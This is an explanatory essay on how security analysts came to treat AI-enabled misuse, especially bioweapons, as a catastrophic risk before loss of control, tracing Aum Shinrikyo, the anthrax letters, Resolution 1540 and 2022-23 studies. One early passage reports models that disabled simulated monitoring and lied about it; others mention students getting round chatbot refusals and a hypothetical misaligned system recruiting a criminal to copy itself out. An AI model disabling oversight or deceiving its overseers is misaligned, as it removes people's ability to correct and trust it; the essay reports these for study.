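# Catastrophic misuse and proliferation: how the security community came to take AI risk seriously

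## What misuse, proliferation and loss of control mean in the debate about AI

On 14 May 2026, while Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the United States and China would begin talks about artificial intelligence (AI). He said the two governments would agree on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A non-state actor is a terrorist group, a criminal gang or an individual who acts without a government. Bessent's reported remarks did not address another danger that has occupied AI researchers for years, that an AI system might escape the control of the people who run it.

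One television interview is weak evidence of how a government thinks, and Bessent had a particular reason to be thinking about criminals. Mythos, a new model from the US company Anthropic, had exposed serious weaknesses in software, and his department was helping the eleven largest banks repair theirs. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Six months later Bessent described the same talks as partly about "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Still, he came to the two subjects in the usual order. People who work on national security first accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe by giving dangerous people better tools. The idea that AI systems might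 be dangerous without such people came later and still meets more doubt.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure (the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and payments).

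Loss of control is harm that an AI system causes by acting outside the direction of the people responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), which more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide, describes a small laboratory example. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs". Some models switched off the simulated monitoring they were under and, when the researchers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. Nobody was harmed, and critics fairly object that an instruction like "at all costs" partly invites this behaviour. The test still illustrates the concern, because nobody had told the models to switch off the monitoring.

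Misuse and loss of control differ in who has the harmful intent. Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because the defences differ. Against misuse, a company tries to keep dangerous abilities away from a hostile user by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests, limiting some functions to vetted customers and guarding the model against theft. These measures do little if the user is harmless and the system is the problem. Then the company has to train the system better and, in case that fails, restrict its access and monitor it as it would an untrusted insider. A system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions is called misalignment, and it is the usual explanation of how loss of control would come about.

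"Intent" is an awkward word for software. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by describing abilities such as deception only in terms of a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about whether the system has experiences. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish misuse, in which a person wants the harm, from loss of control, in which harm can happen although no person wants it.

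Writers also disagree about how bad things must get before "loss of control" applies. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A system that evaded its operators for an afternoon before they shut it down would not meet that definition, though it would count under the broader one given above. They also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer steer. The security debate has mostly concerned active loss of control.

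Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. Shah and colleagues, who acknowledge that their categories overlap, give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the company that built it. A person might also instruct a system to undermine human control, from malice or from a belief that people ought to have less control over AI. Their definition of misuse covers only uses "against the intent of the developer", so it excludes a government that trains its own model to design weapons. That case would be an obvious concern to a defence analyst, so the broader definition, which does not mention the developer, suits the security debate better.

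Measures against misuse and measures against loss of control may not always support each other. If a company builds a model that reliably does what its user asks, the model is less likely to act against its user, but it is also a better assistant for a user who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way. Their argument is philosophical and concerns future systems with general intelligence, and they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. But if they are even partly right, a government that prepares for only one danger can make the other worse.

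### Weapons, uplift and the spread of models

A catastrophic risk is the chance that a single event will cause mass deaths or very large damage. Legislators who use the term set their own numerical thresholds. Most discussion of catastrophic misuse concerns either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, also called weapons of mass destruction.

Whether AI makes such an attack more likely depends on uplift, which is how much better someone does at a dangerous task with AI than with other sources such as the internet. In a hypothetical trial, 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task using the internet, and 30 of another 100 complete it using the internet and an AI model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, and which figure a writer chooses makes a big difference to how alarming the result sounds. Exam scores do not measure uplift.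 The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Converging Risks* (2026) that high marks on virology questions do not necessarily show that a model can help a user do harmful work in biology.

Marginal risk, a related term, has a different baseline. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If three rival companies already offer equally helpful models, a fourth release adds little marginal risk, even though its uplift over the internet is as large as theirs. Two people who use different baselines can therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether the release matters.

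A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the definition moves with the technology, last year's frontier model drops out of the category without losing any of its abilities. Rules that apply only to frontier models need to account for this.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and modify it. A company that keeps its weights private lets customers reach the model only through its own service, where it can limit misuse by refusing requests or closing accounts. It cannot do this when someone runs a copy on other computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open source is a stricter term that normally also covers such things as the code and training data, with permission to study, change and share them.

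These definitions cover the main ways a terrorist group might come to use a powerful model, which 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on large global problems, lists in *Catastrophic AI misuse*: tricking a model past its restrictions (jailbreaking), stealing one, or taking an open-weight one. But 80,000 Hours expects large companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China, rather than terrorists, to control AI that could create new weapons of mass destruction, and it is as concerned about arms races and war between states. In Bessent's sentence, by contrast, the two governments are the guardians and the danger lies elsewhere.

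Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, and nonproliferation is the effort to stop or slow it. Analysts of nuclear proliferation chiefly counted states. An AI capability can spread when someone copies a file of model weights, gets an account on a company's service, or acquires the chips and skill needed to train their own model.

### The security community

The "security community" is a loose label for foreign-policy and defence think tanks, such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security in the United States; organisations that work on arms control or biosecurity (protection against dangerous germs and toxins); intelligence and defence agencies; and the journals their staff read and write for, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Staff move between these organisations, and many have spent their whole careers on nuclear, chemical or biological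 weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists is a good example of an arms-control group that has taken up AI. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded it in November 1945, and it still works to reduce the number and spread of nuclear weapons and to prevent nuclear terrorism. By 2026 it was also holding workshops on AI, with over 300 participants, which led to *Converging Risks*. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation with a strong interest in AI escaping human control, funded the work, so the publication may give that subject more attention than arms-control specialists would have given it on their own.

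Members of this community have different concerns about AI. National security officials tend to think about military advantage and stability between the great powers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity ask whether AI lowers the barriers to misuse. The word "safety" also causes confusion, because an engineer may mean preventing accidents, a security analyst may mean defending against an attacker, and an AI researcher may mean keeping a capable system under control.

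Many of them do share a way of breaking a danger into parts:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat = Intent × Capability

Because the formula multiplies its terms, an enemy with no means and a powerful party with no hostile intent both score zero. Misuse fits the formula as it stands, since the terrorist has the intent and AI raises the capability. Loss of control fits badly because it involves no human enemy. An analyst must either count the AI system as a threat in its own right or treat the problem as a vulnerability, a weakness in human oversight. The Federation's writers warn that the formula is a rule of thumb, and they discuss AI as a possible "threat actor" while using it. The formula therefore doesn't exclude loss of control, but it does make misuse easier to describe.

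People in the debate about misuse, proliferation and loss of control disagree about what AI is. Some see it as a powerful but normal technology, like electricity, whose effects depend on the people and institutions that adopt it. Others think AI systems may become actors themselves. The Federation of American Scientists treats this as a disagreement on which many others depend. Worries about control look exaggerated if AI cannot be an actor, but if it can, a framework that covers only human misuse is incomplete.

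### How nuclear nonproliferation works

The most familiar model for security analysts was the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Its core is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. Five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being, but they promise not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons, and in exchange they keep the right to civil nuclear power. To allow that promise to be checked, they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site. These checks are called nuclear safeguards. Exporting countries add supplier controls. In response to India's use of imported civil technology for its nuclear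 test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common rules on what they sell and to whom. The system depends on controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs one or the other, and both are hard to make and possible to count, so they form a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers control. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested weapons.

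Bessent's phrase about actors who might "get a hold of" models belongs to this tradition. In this view, a model is something that some parties have and others must not obtain. Policies based on this view include export controls on chips and, later, on models. People can accept it without believing that AI could act against its makers, which may be part of its appeal.

Why did people who had spent their careers on weapons accept misuse as a serious risk from AI before they accepted loss of control? And did accepting misuse first help discussion of loss of control, because officials grew used to treating AI as dangerous, or hinder it, because they learned to look for a human culprit?

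## Fear of mass-casualty terrorism before language models

Security analysts had a theory of catastrophic terrorism long before they formed views about AI. It held that some groups wanted to kill thousands of people at once, that a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon would let them do it, and that the main thing stopping them was not knowing how to make one. If that is right, anyone or anything that supplies the missing skill is dangerous, whether an unemployed weapons scientist, a better laboratory technique or a computer program.

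For years, specialists doubted that terrorists wanted to kill large numbers of people. Brian Jenkins, who studied terrorism at RAND, argued in 1975 that terrorists wanted a large audience more than a large number of deaths. Terrorist use of chemical and biological weapons was still "only hypothetical" when US senators held hearings on them in 1989, as staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recalled in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The staff wrote this seven months after a Japanese cult had used a chemical weapon.

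### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed 12 people and injured more than 5,000 by the Senate staff's count, and later counts are a little higher. The cult had started in the 1980s as a yoga studio. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first told his followers that they could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult seems to have turned to mass killing after a 1990 election in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

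Aum had resources that few terrorists have. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*, Senate staff put its assets at more than $1 billion and found that it recruited scientists in Japan and in Russia, where the Soviet collapse had left many out of work. But its biological weapons never worked. Between 1990 and 1993, members made tonnes of material they hoped contained botulinum toxin or anthrax, and sprayed it in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and would probably have failed at a later step if it had.

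The head of the cult's biological programme had trained in virology and lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a long study of the cult, said that such work takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, Center for a New American Security, 2011). Practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down is called tacit knowledge.

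In Washington, the Tokyo subway attack seemed to settle whether terrorists wanted to cause mass casualties. Senator Sam Nunn, whose staff had investigated Aum Shinrikyo, the cult responsible, called a terrorist attack the "top national security threat for years to come", The Spokesman-Review reported. The journal article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* described the subway attack as weakening a long-standing psychological taboo.

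Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study first published in 2011, drew a more mixed lesson from interviews with imprisoned members. They judged that chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists to obtain than biological ones, one of the main conclusions that Wittes (2011) reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. They also found that secrecy had hurt the cult. A handful of leaders did the important work themselves, which kept it hidden but shut out people with better skills. Still, Danzig took little comfort from the failures, which he compared to Russian roulette, in which a group can keep firing blanks until it reaches a loaded chamber, Fox News reported. According to Bleek, Asahara had concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

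All of these lessons come from one very odd organisation. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* points out that cults may be the groups least suited to a biological weapons programme, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. Aum's failure may therefore reflect its own problems more than the difficulty of the work for a calmer and more competent group.

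### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's efforts as the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air.

Officials took the 2001 anthrax letters as proof that even a small biological attack can cause huge disruption. According to CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), the toll could have been considerably worse if the attacker had found a better way to disperse the spores.

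In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, who had worked with anthrax for many years at a US Army laboratory, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the sender had the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, and he had gained it in a government career. He may not have wanted mass deaths, since some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin. The letters are therefore good evidence of what a trained insider could do, but not of what a beginner could do. Analysts now worried about attackers who had both Aum's intent and the letter sender's skill.

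### How the fear became law and policy

After September 2001, governments feared that al-Qaeda would buy a weapon or its parts. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing on nuclear technology, which his network had supplied to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The nonproliferation treaties bound states but did little to restrain private buyers and sellers. The United States drafted a resolution to close this gap, and the five permanent members of the Security Council debated it among themselves for months, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*.

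The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. Under the text, which the Centre for International Law reproduces as the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), every government must:

- give no support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use them;
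- account for and guard the relevant materials, and control their export.

Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, these duties bind all members, including states that had never joined the treaties. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that this was quicker than negotiating a treaty, but that the effect would depend on whether a monitoring committee and supportive states could get governments to comply. The Council set up that committee for two years and has renewed it since. The resolution put no new duty on the nuclear powers to give up their own weapons. It made every state responsible for guarding against non-state actors, the same role Bessent gave Washington and Beijing in 2026.

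In the United States, Congress set up a bipartisan commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. They testified in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman* (2008) that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, but that one could gain the ability quickly by recruiting experts from a national weapons programme. They were therefore "far more concerned that biologists will become terrorists" than that terrorists would become biologists.

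The commission's report, *World at Risk*, warned that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It judged a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. According to the Arms Control Association, the prediction drew more attention and more criticism than the recommendations. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reported that several experts at a counterterrorism conference questioned whether the risk was that high.

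No mass-casualty attack of this kind had occurred by the end of 2013. The forecast is harder to score if read literally, because "use" does not require many deaths, and in April 2013 a man posted the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator without hurting anyone. But the commissioners surely did not have such an attack in mind. It would also have been hard for them to argue that the world had acted in time, because their own follow-up of January 2010 had given the US government a failing grade for its readiness to respond to a biological attack. Still, one miss on a forecast of slightly better than even odds is weak evidence against the forecasters. The sceptics' better argument, as CNAS reports it, is that decades of warnings have passed without a major biological attack.

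### The empowered individual

Other writers worried less about particular groups than about technology giving one person the power to do harm that had once required an army. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made this case in *Our Final Century* (2003), with biology as his main concern. He offered a public bet that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side. The Covid-19 pandemic made the bet hard to settle, because the answer depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory.

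The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its most general form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imagined world where anyone can make a nuclear explosion from household materials. A few people in any large population would want to do it (he calls them the "apocalyptic residual"), and police could not stop all of them. Bostrom concludes that such a world would need extremely effective preventive policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone, and he acknowledges that these powers would be dangerous. He also worried about AI escaping human control, the subject of his better-known book *Superintelligence* (2014).

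Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism, reached a similar concern from actual cases in *Power to the People* (2020), which traces how dynamite and later the Kalashnikov rifle spread to rebels and terrorists. In her account, they rarely adopt the most advanced weapons and instead choose ones that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to get. The danger rises when commercial inventors spread a technology openly and governments don't control it. Her history supports the worry about individuals but casts some doubt on the worry about exotic germs, because terrorists who follow the usual pattern would turn to drones before germs.

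### How a small gain in skill could matter

The theory has a simple arithmetic, which the following invented numbers illustrate:

Expected attacks per year = groups with intent × each group's yearly chance of success

If 100 groups each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, there will be one attack every ten years on average. If the chance rises to 1%, there will be one a year. Each group would still fail 99 times out of 100, so someone studying any single group would consider it hopeless. On the same assumptions, a yearly chance of about 0.14% per group would be enough to make an attack within five years more likely than not, as the commission forecast.

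An AI model with no aims of its own could raise the second number in this sum by answering questions, just as a textbook or a hired expert could.

The number of groups matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. Graham and Talent said that officials judged al-Qaeda to be the only terrorist group intent on a nuclear attack against the United States. With three groups instead of 100, raising each group's annual chance of carrying out an attack from 0.1% to 1% raises the expected rate from one attack in about 333 years to one in about 33.

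The effect of help also depends on how many steps of an attack it improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack takes five steps and a group has a 25% chance of succeeding at each. Its overall chance is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1%. If help raises every step to 40%, the overall chance rises tenfold, to about 1%. If help raises only one step to 40%, the overall chance is about 0.16%. People who fear new technology tend to picture the first case, while the best-known sceptics think the second is closer to the truth.

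### The case that skill is harder to acquire than it looks

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, and Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, have studied why biological weapons programmes fail. In the podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* (Hear This Idea), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the belief that such weapons are easy to make partly to the nuclear model. Materials for a nuclear bomb are scarce, so analysts learned to ask who could get them. Biological materials and equipment have ordinary uses and are much easier to buy, so asking the same question led to the conclusion that almost anyone could build a weapon. Her interviews with veterans of the American and Soviet programmes suggested that the barrier was instead the specific expertise weapons work requires. The Americans, who recruited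 from leading universities, told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's clearest example, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers sent a factory in Kazakhstan detailed instructions and samples, but the staff still could not produce it. They made progress only when scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site. She argues that some of the knowledge belongs to individuals, some to teams and some to the way an organisation works. Covert groups such as Aum are badly placed to build up this knowledge, because the secrecy that protects them also keeps their members from learning from one another.

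Vogel found that the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 had depended on specialised skills that the laboratory had built up over years, although many commentators saw it as proof that anyone could soon build a virus. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, likewise regard the skill to handle living organisms as a greater barrier than the materials, and describe known biological attacks by non-state actors as basic.

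This is strong evidence against the claim that a recipe is enough, but weaker evidence about the future. The state programmes wanted weapons they could produce in bulk and use predictably in war, and a terrorist might settle for much less. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in 2022 that a contagious virus changes the problem, because it multiplies and spreads without a factory. The public record may also be incomplete. CNAS reports that Jeff Alstott, a former official at the US National Security Council, told senators in 2023 that classified files contained "fairly recent close-ish calls", but outsiders cannot check that. Researchers have since run laboratory trials to test whether AI can pass on any of this practical skill.

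Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that if expertise and organisation are the bottleneck, governments gain more by disrupting secret programmes than by restricting each new technology, which is the usual recommendation. She proposes inspections, export controls and help for countries carrying out Resolution 1540. The case of Aum offers some support for her argument. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building weapons plants, but its members expected a raid and dismantled the plants.

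## How AI was added to that fear in 2022 and 2023, and why it persuaded

By the summer of 2023, many politicians had heard that a chatbot might supply the skill Aum Shinrikyo had lacked. The best-known evidence was an overnight run of drug-design software, an hour-long exercise in a university classroom and an unpublished company study. In each case, the alarming conclusion went well beyond what the researchers had observed.

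### A forerunner in 2018

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop at Oxford. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), had 26 authors and argued that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, put them within reach of more people and make some new kinds possible. Its clearest example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to one chosen victim while posing as a friend or colleague. Such messages work better than mass mailings, but they take skilled labour. If software did the research and the writing, an attacker could send them in bulk, even in a language he did not speak.

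Brundage and colleagues illustrated their argument with invented scenarios, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry, and ran no experiments. They warned that some of these scenarios might prove impossible within the five years they considered, and they left open whether attackers or defenders would gain in the long run. Their three domains were digital, physical and political security. Biological weapons were not a domain, but they thought biologists' arguments over publishing dangerous research were a good model for AI researchers.

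The 2018 paper "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had 26 authors. Two of them, Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen, worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Two others, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, and went on to help found Anthropic. The paper considered only deliberate harm and referred readers to the AI safety literature for unintended harm, including a 2016 paper on which Amodei was a lead author. So some of the people who first described AI misuse to security analysts were already working on unintended harm as well.

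### Forty thousand molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small firm in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new drugs. In 2020 it was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons about how someone might misuse such software. To try this, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a colleague, Fabio Urbina, set the firm's program to look for toxic molecules, which it normally helps chemists avoid, and left it running overnight. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program produced 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program rated many of the new ones as more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Ekins and Urbina were uncomfortable enough to stop there, without making or testing any of the substances.

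Their paper, published in 2022, showed that software can quickly produce a long list of molecules it predicts to be poisonous. It did not show that anyone could make them, that they would work as predicted, or that the list would bring an attacker closer to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher who has studied failed weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice, and that regulation could be premature until someone showed a practical effect. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought the speed of the search could still shorten the work. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the whole threat an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. Aum's history supports him, since the cult killed with a nerve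 agent that chemists had known for decades.

The figure of 40,000 spread more widely than the doubts. The company briefed the White House science office. King's College London, where the co-author Filippa Lentzos worked, presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). A writer in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, cited the paper as a sign that the possibilities for malicious use were becoming clear. Anderljung and Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, used it in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* to argue for limits on who can use some AI systems, though they were careful to call the toxins "potential".

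### One hour in a classroom

Drug-design software is a tool for chemists, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the worry shifted to people with no scientific training. Lentzos and colleagues recount that when OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-4 in spring 2023, it said the model's answers were most likely to help individuals and non-state actors without a formal scientific education.

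In June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a demonstration that anyone could picture, carried out in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that scientists already considered threats, outlined how laboratories obtain such viruses and suggested where a beginner might find help. They answered most questions freely, and the students easily got round the occasional refusal.

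Soice and colleagues described their work as a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. They could also use search engines, and no comparison group worked with search engines alone, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots had helped. It involved no laboratory work. Soice and colleagues thought none of the four viruses especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" lead a beginner reliably through the process.

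Soice and colleagues nonetheless drew a much stronger conclusion. They blamed the chatbots' failure mostly on the lack of a publicly known virus that would cause a pandemic, and predicted that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified some. This assumes that the need for practical skill is a small obstacle. They reasoned that published instructions were already very detailed, and that an unskilled person could pay a legitimate laboratory to do the difficult part. But detailed instructions had not been enough for the Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan. Hiring skilled people is a better answer to the tacit-knowledge objection, but an hour of questions to a chatbot could not test whether it would work.

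Another paper from June 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, connected the new worry about AI to past cases. One hypothesis about Aum's biological failures is that its lead scientist misunderstood something basic about the organism he was working with, and a chatbot might have corrected him. The paper leaves open whether the chatbots of the time taught such things better than a search engine. The Aum example is also weaker if Bleek is right that the cult would probably have failed at a later step anyway.

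Soice and colleagues called their remedies "nonproliferation measures", a term arms-control specialists would have recognized. They wanted outsiders to test models before release, developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and suppliers to screen all orders for synthetic DNA.

Lentzos and colleagues recount that *Science* ran a news story about the exercise, that many reports followed, and that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned before his AI summit in November 2023 that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. The leaders at the summit gave a similar warning in a joint declaration. Lentzos and colleagues think the reports helped bring the subject to policymakers' attention, which is plausible, though politicians were hearing the same thing from AI companies.

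### Amodei's testimony to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present. Within two or three years, people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. Later, autonomous systems might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks, because they combined "imminence and severity".

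Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply knowledge that the harder steps towards a biological weapon require and that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this trend, Amodei wrote that there was a substantial risk that AI could supply all of it within two to three years unless suitable guardrails were put in place.

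The study's finding about existing models was modest, and the danger Amodei described was a forecast about later ones. He based the forecast on the pace of the whole field, where the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the software were all growing. That growth doesn't show that skill at laboratory work improves at the same rate. The study might have helped readers judge the forecast, but Amodei offered senators a private briefing instead. Early in 2024 a sceptic writing in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, objected that the public deserved to know more before accepting the regulation Amodei wanted, and that papers on the subject tended to support their claims by citing other papers that offered no evidence either. Anthropic had an obvious reason not to publish a full account, which might help an attacker, but outsiders then had to take its word.

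Amodei left the condition about guardrails out of his spoken remarks, and CNAS left it out when it summarised the written version a year later. But CNAS did ask whether his claim, and similar ones by Sunak and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, were true. It judged that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal, but still called AI help for non-state actors seeking biological agents the most pressing concern. Its main reason was that models were starting to explain why an experiment had gone wrong, which is close to what tacit knowledge provides.

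### Six explanations

Few security analysts in this period argued that loss of control was impossible. Most left it outside their subject, which may reflect doubt or just a division of labour. At least six things could explain why misuse was easier to accept: it involves a human enemy, it has precedents, governments already had people responsible for it, researchers could test for it immediately, taking it seriously did not require belief in human-level AI, and political opponents could agree about it.

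AI misuse may have persuaded people partly because it involved an enemy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher who was another of the 26 authors in 2018, finds the danger credible because enough people have bad intentions, terrorist groups included, to assume that some will try. That is enough for an analyst trained to multiply intent by capability. Yet CNAS counts accidents by well-meaning scientists among the sources of catastrophic biological risk, and complains that policymakers have underrated them. Its analysts, at least, could take a danger seriously when nobody intended harm. The complaint suggests that policymakers find this harder, so the presence of an enemy may explain their response better than it explains the specialists'.

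Precedent also made the fear persuasive. CNAS supports its case with the anthrax letters, and Toner writes that people have "a lot of experience" of new technologies that put stronger tools into the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves. This lack of experience makes her less confident that society would adapt to such machines in time.

But precedent doesn't explain which kind of misuse became most prominent. Cyberattacks were routine long before 2023. Brundage and colleagues could already cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, and the hacking of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Biological attacks have been extremely rare, as Lentzos and colleagues stress. If a long record of successful attacks persuaded people, Amodei would have emphasised cyberattacks, but he only listed them and singled out biology. Perhaps one serious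 attempt is enough to persuade people. Aum had tried to kill a city's inhabitants with germs, and nobody in 2023 could name a comparable case of an AI system escaping its operators.

Governments also already had officials responsible for this problem, partly because of Resolution 1540. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI in late 2023, he could assign the biological question to existing departments such as Homeland Security and Energy. Not all government-funded research supported the alarm. The State Department's arms-control bureau sponsored the article in which Lentzos and colleagues called the risk from AI hypothetical.

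The people at the Senate hearing, however, did not think the existing agencies were good enough. In the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he had concluded that the country needed a new regulatory agency. Amodei proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which specializes in measurement. Existing agencies probably do more to explain how quickly governments acted on the worry than why people came to share it.

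Researchers could begin testing for either danger. The drug-design run took a night, the classroom exercise an hour and Anthropic's study six months, and each produced results that officials could be briefed on. Amodei called the long-term risks "abstract and distant" by comparison, but he also told the senators that Anthropic had built tests for early signs of them, and that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, was trying to develop tests of whether an autonomous system could escape control. The difference may have been how easily an outsider could interpret the results. A virologist can recognise a dangerous answer about a virus, but it is much harder to know what a model's behaviour in an artificial test implies about the world outside. This is a guess, since no survey of analysts from these years confirms it.

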